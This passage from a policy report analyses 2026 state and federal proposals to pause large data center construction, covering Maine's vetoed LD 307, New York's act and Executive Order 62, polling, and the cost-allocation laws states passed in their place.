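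**Lost investment.** In Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said a statewide pause would signal that a state is "closed for business" and send investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to its neighbors. Koutroubas (2026), writing for New Hampshire's general contractors, used the same phrase against that state's bill. The coalition's Khara Boender also used it in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*, but against a bill that would have ended tax breaks. Legislators can't learn much from this warning about how harmful a pause would be if the industry gives the same warning about losing a tax exemption.

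Boender said that the industry pays more than $1.8 billion a year in state and local taxes in Georgia and supports more than 176,000 jobs, but most of that presumably comes from existing data centers, which Georgia's pause bills would have left running. Georgia also uses a tax exemption to attract data centers. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* cites state estimates that the exemption will cost about $2.5 billion in state and local revenue in fiscal 2026. A state audit put the loss at $474 million in sales tax for 2025, so the size of the subsidy is also uncertain.

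Sacchieri answered the investment argument by saying that "the goal is not to halt progress". In OK Energy Today's *Senator says data center moratorium would give assurances to ratepayers* (2026), she said that Oklahoma should find out what it doesn't know before making decisions it can't reverse. She is right that a pause is easier to undo than a finished campus. But her pause would have lasted more than three years, and a developer in a hurry would not have waited. Breana Wheeler of BREEAM USA, which sets standards for sustainable buildings, told Commercial Property Executive that a moratorium "might as well be a ban" to an industry this concerned with speed.

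**Construction jobs.** Unions elsewhere shared the New York operating engineers' worry about lost work. Tom Dicklich, who leads Minnesota's building trades council, told MPR News that companies are "going to build [data centers] somewhere" and that Minnesota should want the projects because it has strong labor standards (*At Minnesota Capitol, pushback from unions, industry halted new regulations*, 2026). He also asked lawmakers to wait to see the effects of a 2025 state law that makes large data centers pay the full cost of their electricity.

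McEwen replied that the state should do its "due diligence" before companies "run roughshod" over small towns. That does not really answer Dicklich's point about jobs. The construction work could be lost if the developer doesn't wait out a pause, and even a two-year delay would leave union members without income from the project in the meantime. McEwen has a better answer on the 2025 law, which deals mainly with electricity bills. The law requires large data centers to consider water-saving cooling but not to use it, and the study she wanted would also have covered the environment and local infrastructure.

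**Competition with China.** A Trump administration official told Larreal that data centers help the United States outpace its global competitors and are crucial to "economic prosperity, national security, and scientific leadership." Jason Anavitarte, the Republican majority leader in Georgia's Senate, said he did not want China to "one-up us." He was sponsoring a repeal of Georgia's tax breaks for data centers at the time, so he evidently thought a state could stop subsidizing them without letting China get ahead.

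Brian Chisholm, one of the four Republicans behind Maryland's pause bill, told Larreal that nobody was "going to slow down data or AI right now" and that the technology had great potential "if it's done correctly". This is a reasonable position for a state legislator, because a pause in Maryland does not stop a company from building in Ohio.

The argument about China is also hard to combine with the one about investment. If a developer responds to a pause by moving to a neighboring state, the first state loses the jobs but the country still gets the data center. If the developer can't move, the country loses capacity, but neighboring states don't gain anything. Opponents can't count both losses in full for the same project. The argument about China becomes stronger if many states pause at once, or if Congress imposes a pause.

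**Local control.** In South Dakota, local officials and industry representatives argued that counties and cities should decide for themselves whether to pause. Supporters of Senate Bill 232 said a statewide halt would give local governments time to sort out their zoning and infrastructure. The bill's Republican sponsor, Taffy Howard, said afterward that the committee had sided with lobbyists over residents.

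Sarah Mooradian of CURE, a Minnesota advocacy group that supported the pause there, gave a better reason for the state to step in when she told MPR News that without statewide guidelines, local governments compete to offer developers the best deal.

Michigan's sponsors also had to contend with Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor, who said she opposed any effort to block data center development, according to States Newsroom. Jennifer Wortz, the lead sponsor, had asked for more time rather than a permanent ban, but a veto still seemed likely, and overriding one in Michigan takes two-thirds of both chambers.

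Speaking for the contractors, Koutroubas told New Hampshire's committee, "We can study impacts without stopping construction," and pointed to three other bills on local regulation, taxes and utility reporting. This was the most direct objection to the claim that a pause gives states needed time. Maryland was already studying impacts without stopping construction. The outcomes of the milder bills are a fairer test of whether legislators who rejected a pause were willing to regulate in some other way.

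### What legislatures did instead

South Dakota is the clearest case of a state that rejected a pause and then passed rules. Its committees considered nine data center bills on February 18, and three survived, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives* (2026). One of them, Senate Bill 135, whose water reports the previous section described, passed committee 5–4.

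The law requires electricity providers to have separate terms for data centers of 10 MW or more that make them reimburse all the costs "fairly attributed" to them. It also covers costs left behind when a data center leaves or sharply cuts its demand. If a utility spends $50 million on a line and substation for an 80 MW data center that closes after paying back $20 million, the owner would still owe the remaining $30 million. The calculation is harder if the line also serves a growing town, and the law does not define "fairly".

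Under the law, the state also "may not preempt or otherwise limit" local authority to restrict or prohibit data centers. In effect, the legislature declined to impose a pause but confirmed that counties could. A similar provision in Texas would have settled the argument in Hood County. However, a later legislature can repeal the provision like any other law.

In committee, the South Dakota bill would also have banned tax exemptions for data centers. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital, which planned a 500 MW data center in Deuel County, testified that with such a ban "we're just not coming." Senator Casey Crabtree offered a nearly identical bill without the ban, but the committee rejected it. The law published by the South Dakota Legislature nevertheless contains no ban, so it ended up close to Crabtree's version. Thompson and Richesin's roundup mistakenly describes the ban as part of the law.

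Legislators also rejected a 50-year sales tax exemption for the industry and an expanded rebate program, according to *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law* (Haiar, 2026). Applied Digital had said it would build in Deuel County only with an exemption. If the company meant it, refusing the exemption could keep that project out for longer than Howard's pause, which would have ended in June 2027. Howard called Senate Bill 135 a good start but still wanted action on noise and more efficient cooling, KDSJ reported.

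Other states also concentrated on electricity costs. The North Dakota Legislative Council describes new laws in Alabama, Florida, Oklahoma and Tennessee that are meant to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers. Oklahoma's requires contracts of at least 10 years, so a data center can't leave soon after the utility has built for it. The size thresholds vary a lot. Alabama's law starts at 150 MW, so it would cover only the largest of the hypothetical 30 MW, 80 MW and 450 MW projects. Oklahoma's starts at 75 MW and would cover two, and South Dakota's would cover all three.

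Maryland's legislature rejected the pause and put several milder measures into a large energy bill, the Utility RELIEF Act. The act lowers the threshold for a large-load customer from 100 MW to 25 MW, in response to the state consumer advocate's complaint about the old threshold. It also lowers the required load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) from 80% to 60%. These customers must register with the state and report their energy and water use, but the public will see only combined, anonymous figures. The Data Center Alliance of Maryland, an industry group, welcomed that confidentiality and the failure of both a stricter reporting bill and a ban on nondisclosure agreements.

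Lawmakers in at least 28 states introduced bills to change data center tax breaks in 2026, but far fewer states enacted cuts. Georgia's attempts failed, and Maryland kept its sales tax exemption, though it barred data centers from special tax districts in Baltimore. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new tax credits, which would have let construction continue. Bloomberg Government's *States Move Cautiously to Rein in Booming Data Center Buildout* (2026) also describes a voluntary approach in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits and tax credits to developers who supply their own power, consult residents and hire locally.

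In the same article, Diorio called some of the states' efforts "reactionary" and said any rules should apply to every large electricity user. He has a point about costs, since a new power line costs the same whether it supplies a data center or a steel mill.

Some states passed no pause and little else on data centers. New Hampshire's House voted 185–156 against a separate electricity rate for large users, which one Republican called "a data center killer bill in disguise", according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. Minnesota added no new restrictions in 2026.

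Wisconsin considered four major bills and enacted none. A Republican bill on costs and water reporting passed the Assembly 53–44 but never got a Senate floor vote. Husch Blackwell's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, a law firm's briefing, attributes this to its requirement for on-site renewable energy, which environmentalists, utilities, unions and the industry all opposed. The firm thinks this deadlock strengthens the case for a pause, because construction goes on while lawmakers fail to agree. But Wisconsin's proposed pause would have lasted until the state had comprehensive new standards, and a legislature this divided might not have passed them for many years.

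### The White House pledge and the federal pause bill

On March 4, technology companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for their own power and grid connections. If they keep that promise everywhere, it removes one of the main reasons for a pause.

State commissions, however, decide how most utilities divide their costs among customers. A household whose bill went up probably could not sue a company for breaking the pledge. The pledge becomes enforceable when a utility writes it into a contract or a state writes it into a rate, as South Dakota's law requires. It also covers only the companies that signed it, which leaves out developers with no named tenant, like the one in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania. Chisholm thought such commitments were a step in the right direction but still wanted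 legislation.

Three weeks later, on March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national pause, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt the construction and upgrading of data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). A national pause would prevent developers from moving to the next state, but the argument about China is also strongest against a national pause. To address that argument, the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. The ban might slow some competitors, but it would not affect chips that China makes itself.

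The halt would end only when Congress passed a law that kept data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment and let communities reject them. The law would also have to provide for government review of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates. Few of the state bills included similar conditions. Even if a legislator only wanted to protect ratepayers, the halt would continue until Congress had met the other conditions too.

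The bill includes a serious disclosure rule, under which the Energy Department would publish each project's financing, energy use and water use, starting when the developer acquires the land. None of the state laws in the previous section requires this much so early. But Congress could pass this rule without the pause. Thompson and Richesin thought the bill's breadth and vagueness suggested "theatrics". There is no sign that the bill has advanced.

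### What the polls measured

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports on a survey from March 2–18, while many of the state bills were failing. It found that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their local area. Of all adults surveyed, 48% were strongly opposed and only 7% were strongly in favor. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

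Majorities of both parties were opposed, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. Opposition was highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), where most of the failed bills were. The two legislatures that later passed pauses, Maine's and New York's, are in the East, where opposition was 68%. Public opposition alone is therefore a poor predictor of where a pause will pass.

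One reason may be that Gallup did not ask about pauses. Someone can object to a data center nearby and still want the state to have the tax revenue from one farther away. MultiState cites other polling in which people were not strongly opposed to data centers in general, but most would oppose one within three miles of home. That is consistent with most of the state bills stalling, because a town council hears from people who live near a proposed site, while most state legislators represent districts that may not have one.

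Wisconsin comes closer to a direct conflict between voters and lawmakers. UpNorthNews' *The WI Legislature failed to improve data center oversight. So now what?* cites a Marquette Law School poll in which 70% of respondents said that data centers cost more than they are worth. The respondents were judging data centers in general, and the legislature still passed nothing. Some of them might have been content with better rules, so the poll does not show that 70% wanted a pause.

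In a separate April survey, Gallup asked people for their reasons. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth gave economic reasons such as higher utility bills. The cost laws that states passed instead of pauses mainly address these economic complaints. Even a law that divides electricity costs correctly does little for a resident worried about a well or noise. Among people who favored a local data center, 55% mentioned jobs, as the building trades did in Minnesota.

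## Maine passes a pause and the governor vetoes it

On April 14, 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide pause on large data centers, LD 307. No other state's pause bill had cleared even one chamber, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Nation's First State Data Center Moratorium Vetoed by Maine Governor* (2026). Ten days later, Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a data center planned at a closed paper mill in Jay, a town of fewer than 5,000 people. She then ordered much the same study the bill had called for, which makes Maine a useful test of whether a state needs a pause as well as a study.

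### What LD 307 would have stopped

The bill began in January 2025 as a placeholder. In February 2026 its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, a Democrat who chairs the legislature's energy committee, proposed adding a pause until July 1, 2028, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). The committee shortened the proposed pause by eight months.

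The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* contains the pause that both chambers adopted. It would have barred any municipality, state agency or "quasi-independent state entity" from approving a data center with a load of 20 MW or more, or accepting an application for one, until November 1, 2027. The pause covered approvals for development, construction and operation, so a developer with a finished building and one missing permit would have had to wait. The amendment did not cancel permits that agencies had already issued. Unlike New York's bill, it did not specify whether adjoining buildings with the same owner counted as one data center, so a developer might have avoided the pause by splitting up a campus.

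The pause would have lasted just over 15 months, though news reports often called it an 18-month pause. Ordinary laws from that session took effect on July 29, according to *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a client update from the law firm Preti Flaherty.

During that time, a new Maine Data Center Coordination Council, chaired by the state's energy commissioner, would have studied the industry. The other 13 seats would have gone to six state officials, three people from electric utilities, and one person each from the Maine Municipal Association, the Wabanaki Alliance (a coalition of tribal nations), an environmental group and a labor organization, with none for the data center industry.

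The bill gave the council eight tasks. It had to review other states' laws, estimate how much demand data centers would add to the grid, find ways to protect ratepayers, assess the effects on water and land, and check which state programs and financial tools applied to data centers. It also had to clarify each agency's role in dealing with developers and advise towns on assessing projects, including through community benefit agreements. Finally, it had to consider "data-sharing requirements" for proposed data centers, including nondisclosure agreements, and identify what officials need to know about a site's power and water use.

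Because of that last task, LD 307 fit Engineering News-Record's account of what pauses were for better than most of the early bills did. The bill would have stopped approvals while officials worked out, among other things, what companies should have to disclose. But the council could only have made recommendations, and the bill itself required no company to disclose anything.

The deadlines were also coordinated, unlike those in Georgia's longer bill. The council's report was due on February 1, 2027, nine months before the pause ended, and the energy committee could then have introduced a bill based on it. If legislators had passed that bill by early summer, it could have taken effect before developers could apply again. The committee's version set aside $95,000 for the study, much less than one year of Oklahoma's study would have cost.

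### Writing the rules first

Sachs wanted Maine to have a policy before the industry arrived. She told Bloomberg Government that states with rapid development were "now trying to claw back or change" their policies (*Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The governor's own task force on artificial intelligence had also recommended in the fall of 2025 that Maine plan how to respond to data center proposals.

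The Maine Monitor counted eight small data centers in Maine, but several larger projects were planned. Sachs said that some of them became public only after she had proposed the bill. One of the larger projects was at the former Loring Air Force Base, where the developer had arranged for 24 MW from the local utility in addition to the 2 MW already in its building. The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reported that the pause could have limited the project's size. Lewiston's city council had already unanimously rejected another 24 MW project.

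The largest known project was in Jay, at the Androscoggin Mill, which had once employed more than a thousand people and closed in 2023. JGT2 Redevelopment bought the site that December and later demolished about 425,000 square feet of unusable buildings. Bangor Daily News' *Proposed Maine data-center ban would kill plans for an old paper mill* (2026) revealed in March that JGT2 had an agreement for Sentinel Data Centers, a national company, to occupy a million square feet of the mill. Work was supposed to begin in July.

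The data center would have taken over the mill's agreement with Central Maine Power for 82 MW, four times the bill's threshold and about as much as 69,000 average households use. Tony McDonald, one of the developers, said the utility thought the local grid could supply up to 200 MW without improvements, and that the data center would pay for any improvements that proved necessary. The developers also planned to use far less water than the mill had, tear down its gas-fired power plant and build a solar field. If all this was true, Jay was a much better site than farmland with no power lines.

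### The exemption

Some legislators wanted to allow projects like Jay's. The energy committee had sent the House a second version of the bill, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, with the same end date. This version would have let developers ask the Public Utilities Commission for an exemption, and the commission would have decided each request in a formal proceeding.

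To qualify for an exemption, the developer needed control of the site and either a binding grid agreement or the utility's written confirmation that it had the capacity, all before the law took effect. The developer also had to show that it could promptly sign a construction contract and commit the money. The commission had to find that the data center would not materially raise other customers' electricity or gas costs or harm local water supplies. Even an exempt project could have received no new state financial incentives until November 2027.

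The House voted 80–62 on March 26 for the version without an exemption. On April 6 it rejected an amendment 29–115. The amendment was probably the exemption for Jay that Mills had asked for, because Central Maine reported that lawmakers had rejected such an exemption and the roll calls show no other failed amendment.

Ambureen Rana, a Bangor Democrat who supported the pause, argued against an exemption because a data center's effects could reach beyond the town that hosts it. That is true of electricity costs, but the rejected version would have required the commission to check those costs before granting an exemption.

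The other argument was that nobody had shown the Jay project would do what its developers promised. Sachs said some of its permits were for an earlier project that was not a data center and agencies had not yet issued others. Her committee had asked for proof that the site would use little water and energy, but she told the House, "We were not provided those details," according to Budion (2026) in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*.

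This was a good reason not to exempt Jay by name, but a weaker reason to reject the commission's review, which would have required the developer to produce the evidence that Sachs wanted. The review would have cost about $200,000 for consultants. The supporters may also have doubted that the commission would turn down a project with so much political backing.

### The veto

The final votes on LD 307 came on April 14, 79–62 in the House and 21–13 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*. Some news reports had described the bill's passage as final on April 9, because both chambers seemed to have finished with it the day before. But the Senate held it back with other bills that needed funding, and legislators amended it again on April 13.

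In her veto letter of April 24, Mills agreed with most of the argument for the bill (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). "A moratorium is appropriate," she wrote, given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She supported the council's goals and promised to set up a similar body herself. She objected that the final bill made no exception for Jay, and said she would have signed it if it had.

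The letter describes a $550 million project that was under contract and had received several permits. It would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and pay substantial property tax. Mills wrote that the closure of the mill had been "devastating" for the area and that earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written to ask for an exemption.

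Those letters are weaker evidence of local support than they look. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* that emails later showed the developer had solicited letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto. The signers may well have meant what they wrote, since residents of a town that has lost its main employer have reason to want a new one.

Mills and Sachs also gave different accounts of how long the town had known about the plan. Mills wrote that Jay had worked on the data center project for two years, while Sachs said town officials learned it was a data center only after she introduced her bill. Both could be partly right if the town spent most of those two years on redeveloping the mill and the data center was proposed only near the end.

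The industry was pleased with the veto. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition had repeated his group's "closed for business" warning. Patrick Woodcock, who leads the state chamber of commerce, had urged Mills to veto what he called a "blanket moratorium", a fair description of the version that passed.

The day before the veto, Mills signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from some state tax incentive programs (Budion, 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*).

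### The override vote

Supporters needed two-thirds of those present in each chamber to override the veto, and they had never had that many. The House voted 72 to 65 in favor of an override on April 29, with 13 members not voting. That was 20 short of the 92 votes required, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026), and seven fewer than supporters had on April 14.

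Accounts differ on whether the Senate also voted on the override. Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* reported a 20–11 Senate vote on LD 307. According to Preti Flaherty, the Senate's 20–11 vote that day was on Mills's veto of LD 1911, a bill about sealing criminal records. An override starts in the chamber where the bill's sponsor sits, so the Senate had nothing to decide once the House had upheld the veto of LD 307. LegiScan lists no Senate vote on LD 307 after April 14.

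The House debated for more than an hour. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, argued that data centers matter for national security and that "our enemies" would not stop building them. Another Republican, Steven Foster, said the veto was about local control. That argument fits Jay poorly, because the town apparently had no vote on the data center. The town manager had said the project would not need local approval, according to Central Maine's *Androscoggin Mill*.

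Sachs accused Mills of giving up protection for 1.4 million residents in exchange for one project's unproven promise of 100 jobs. Daniel Ankeles, a Democrat, thought the Jay project might have survived the pause in some form. Tracy Quint, a Republican, blamed both parties for refusing to exempt the project. Her criticism was fair, because Mills had said publicly before the final vote that she wanted an exemption. Legislators who thought the pause was urgent lost all of it because they would not exempt one project.

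Sachs also warned that towns would now be "scrambling to write their own rules" without the state's help. Bangor's city council had already passed a six-month pause on April 13, and one member cited the lack of a state framework. Wiscasset also had a pause under way, with no set date for finishing the work, according to Route Fifty.

### A study without a pause

Mills created her own panel, the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, on the day the override failed. Its report is due on January 29, 2027, three days before the deadline LD 307 would have set for the study.

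The new council has much the same goals and many of the same members as the one in the bill. *Executive Order 5* (Mills, 2026) added seats for higher education and for at least two private organizations representing large electricity users, data center developers or real estate developers. The private organizations' seats went to a research laboratory and a construction company. The heads of the state's energy and environment departments co-chair the 17-member council.

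The order omits the bill's tasks on NDAs, data-sharing requirements and community benefit agreements. The council can still discuss these subjects, but the order does not require it to consider disclosure, as the bill would have. The order also exempts the council's records and deliberations from the state's law on public records and meetings, an odd choice for a study of an industry often accused of secrecy. In practice, the council opened its meetings to the public and invited comments.

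The order was stronger on electricity bills. It directed the energy department to work with the Public Utilities Commission "as soon as possible" on ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' costs. In May the department asked the commission to start gathering information, and the commission opened a case, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council.

The council first met on June 3 and spent the summer on the environment, energy and economic development. At the July meeting, some members suggested rules specific to the industry because the federal government had cut back its environmental protections. Staff from the state's environment department replied that Maine's own regulations were robust, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026). At the public listening sessions that followed, Sachs said the state should require thorough environmental reviews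 from developers, States Newsroom reported. Another speaker wanted to protect farmland from data centers, as Maine had already done with solar projects.

By early December, the council had published a draft, which is still open for public comment. It calls for thorough protections for the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would also take away several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*), which is similar to LD 713's approach. These are only recommendations, but the council produced them in six months while developers remained free to apply for permits.

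The final report, which can include proposed legislation, will go to a new governor, Hannah Pingree, and a newly elected legislature. Ankeles had promised during the override debate, "This is not over," but by early December there was no sign of a new pause bill for 2027. New York had meanwhile become the first state with a pause in force.

### What happened in Jay

The project Mills had protected stalled within two months. On June 11, Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, wrote that Sentinel did not intend to go ahead, according to Sun Journal's *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* (2026). She had heard this from JGT2. The July groundbreaking was off, and the jobs were on hold. Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026) reported that Sachs said the benefits had seemed "overstated at best".

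Sentinel's withdrawal supports her complaint that nobody had tested the developer's promises. It doesn't prove that the pause would have been harmless, since months of argument over whether to ban the project may have helped drive Sentinel away. It also shows how the rejected exemption might have worked. By July 29, when the law would have taken effect, JGT2 had lost the company that was supposed to run the data center. JGT2 would have struggled to convince the commission that it could finance and build one promptly.

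In November, JGT2 tried again, submitting new permit applications to state regulators (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). The next day Pingree, then governor-elect, said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

LD 307 would have barred state agencies from accepting those applications for another year. Without it, the applications arrived while the council was still working on its recommendations, and regulators may have to rule on them before the legislature can turn any recommendations into law. This is the strongest argument for a pause to come out of Maine, because the state could study data centers without one but could not make the largest known project wait for the results.

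JGT2 plans to answer residents' questions at an open house on December 10, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*. The advisory council is due to meet the same day.

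## New York: the legislature's act and the governor's order

New York has one data center pause in force and another awaiting the governor's decision. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop new state environmental approvals for large data centers for a year. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued Executive Order 62, a narrower pause that took effect that day. As of early December, she had neither signed nor vetoed the act, and she had until the end of the year to do so.

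The act would permanently require developers to tell residents how much power and water a project would use, while the order does not require companies to tell residents anything.

### From three years to one

The bill that Liz Krueger and Anna Kelles introduced in February would have stopped state and local permits for at least three years while agencies studied data centers and then wrote rules. Hochul at first did not want any pause. In May she told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," and said she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). By the end of the month she was looking at the idea "intensely", according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*.

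Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state Senate's technology committee, introduced the new bill (S10642 in the Senate, A11560 in the Assembly) on June 1. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that it combined parts of at least four of her earlier bills, and the New York State Senate (2026) lists bills by other senators that were also included. Both chambers passed it three days later, as the session was ending. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the vote as 102–39 in the Assembly and 44–16 in the Senate, but TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives the Senate vote as 43–17.

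The new bill shortened the pause to a fixed one-year term and did not affect local permits, but it also contained many of the rules that the February bill had told agencies to write later. This weakens the claim that states need a pause to write disclosure rules, because New York's legislators wrote theirs before any state study of data centers had begun and put them in the same bill as the pause.

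### What the act would do

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The pause would last one year from the date Hochul signed the act. It would not apply to projects already under construction, or to renewals and modifications of existing permits. Like the February bill, the act would count commonly owned buildings on the same site as one data center.

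The department would also have to study data centers across the state. The study would cover largely the same topics as the one in the February bill, plus the public money that data centers receive, including local tax breaks, and their electricity discounts. The public would have at least 120 days to comment on a draft, with hearings in at least five regions.

The final study is due 18 months after the act becomes law, six months after the pause ends. If Hochul signed on December 31, 2026, the department could approve data centers again from the end of 2027, but its study might not appear until the end of June 2028. Georgia's longer pause bill had the same flaw. The flaw would matter less in New York because the act's main rules do not depend on the study.

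One of the act's rules would put data centers of 20 MW or more in a separate customer class for electricity, gas and water. Utilities sort customers into classes, such as households and large industrial users, and set rates for each one. Factories in the same class as a data center can end up paying part of its costs.

If a utility spent $60 million on a substation for an 80 MW data center, the act would require the data center class to cover all of it. Regulators would also have to work out each year how much data centers had raised the price of power and gas, and charge them for the increase. This is much harder to calculate because fuel costs and the weather also affect those prices.

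A separate class can also fail if it has only one member. If the 80 MW data center closed before the utility had recovered the $60 million, nobody would be left in the class to pay. The act allows regulators to demand a bond or letter of credit against this risk but does not require them to. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put the new rates fully into effect, so the first data centers approved after the pause might operate for a while without them.

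Other parts of the act apply to data centers of 5 MW or more. These data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. They would have to generate as much of that renewable power on site as is feasible, but could also buy it under contract. Campbell describes the requirement as a duty to produce their own energy, which leaves out the option to buy.

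The renewable rule applies to data centers that are already open. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) points out that the act could also affect existing sites whose cooling uses a lot of water. The one-year pause on new projects is therefore a fairly small part of what the industry would face if Hochul signed the act.

### What the order does

Executive Order 62 directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to pause applications for discretionary permits to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. Discretionary permits are those that officials can refuse or attach conditions to. They can include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026).

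Whether the pause applies to a project also depends on whether its application is complete, which the department decides before reviewing it in full. Applications it had found complete before July 14 can go ahead, while all others have to wait, including any filed later. Local governments can still issue their own permits, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A town can therefore approve a site plan during the pause, though the developer may be unable to build without the state permits.

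The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which staffs the state's utility regulator, finishes a generic environmental impact statement on data centers and a formal findings statement. The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

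Unlike the February bill, the order ends the pause when the study is finished, whether or not any rules follow. It directs regulators to consider a "Grid Acceleration Fund", which data centers would pay into for grid improvements. It also directs them to review whether the state's water withdrawal rules suit such large users. Neither instruction guarantees a new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) reports a 12-month deadline for the water review.

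Hochul's staff said she chose an executive order so she could act as quickly as possible, and that she was still negotiating with legislators, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The act would also take effect as soon as she signed it, so speed can't be the whole explanation. The order let her start a pause without accepting the act's renewable power targets, new rate class or lower threshold. It is also easier to undo, because a governor can withdraw it without the legislature.

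### The community investment framework

The order also required Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a guide for towns negotiating with data center developers. The agency's July outline suggested a contribution of $1 million for each megawatt a project is expected to draw from the utility, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). At that rate, the contribution for a 50 MW data center would be $50 million, two and a half times what Lancaster, Pennsylvania, got for its whole complex.

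Towns can use this figure in negotiations, but the order does not require developers to pay it. A developer that builds its own gas plant draws less from the utility, so the formula might produce a lower figure even though the plant adds to local air pollution.

Law firms expected the finished framework by mid-September, while Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives November as the date. Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government, wanted the money to go to community-wide measures rather than "goodies to buy off individual residents". The same objection applies to part of the legislature's act, which would make developers pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in residents' homes. Unlike the framework, the act makes its program compulsory, and regulators would set the amount developers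 pay.

Towns are acting before the state finishes. The Town of Lysander's *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026) lists what members of a town committee near Syracuse thought a community benefit agreement should contain. They wanted the developer to pay for all upgrades to power, water, sewers and roads, and to add more green electricity to the grid than the data center takes from it. The list has a column for transparency measures, but a town can get those only if the developer agrees.

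### The act and the order compared

| | Responsible Data Center Development Act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Passed by both chambers, not signed | In force since July 14 |
| Size threshold for the pause | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | All new approvals from the environmental department | The department's discretionary permits |
| Local permits | Continue | Continue |
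| Projects that can proceed | Those under construction when the act takes effect | Those whose applications were complete before July 14 |
| Changes to existing permits | Continue | Paused if they are discretionary and for an expansion |
| What ends the pause | One year passes | The study and findings are finished |
| State study | By the environmental department, within 18 months | By the Department of Public Service, no deadline |
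| Disclosure to residents | Detailed notice at least 30 days before a public hearing | None required |
| Electricity costs | Separate rate class, fully in place by June 2030 | Regulators consider a fund and other charges |
| Renewable power | A third from 2030, rising to 90% from 2040 | No requirement |
| Community benefits | Developers must fund a program | Guidance for local negotiations |

Some projects could proceed under the act but not under the order, and vice versa. Suppose two developers each plan a 300 MW data center, and Hochul signs the act on December 31. The first developer had a complete application on July 1 but has neither its permit nor a construction crew by the end of the year. The order never affected this project, but the act would stop it for a year. The second developer has started building but still has an incomplete application for one discretionary permit it needs.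 The order holds up that permit, while the act would exempt the project.

The act's exemption gives developers a reason to start construction before Hochul signs the bill, which she has had since June. Her order has probably limited this, since a large project may not be able to start legally without the permits the order puts on hold. If she signed the bill, both pauses would apply until one ended, unless she withdrew the order.

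### What residents would learn

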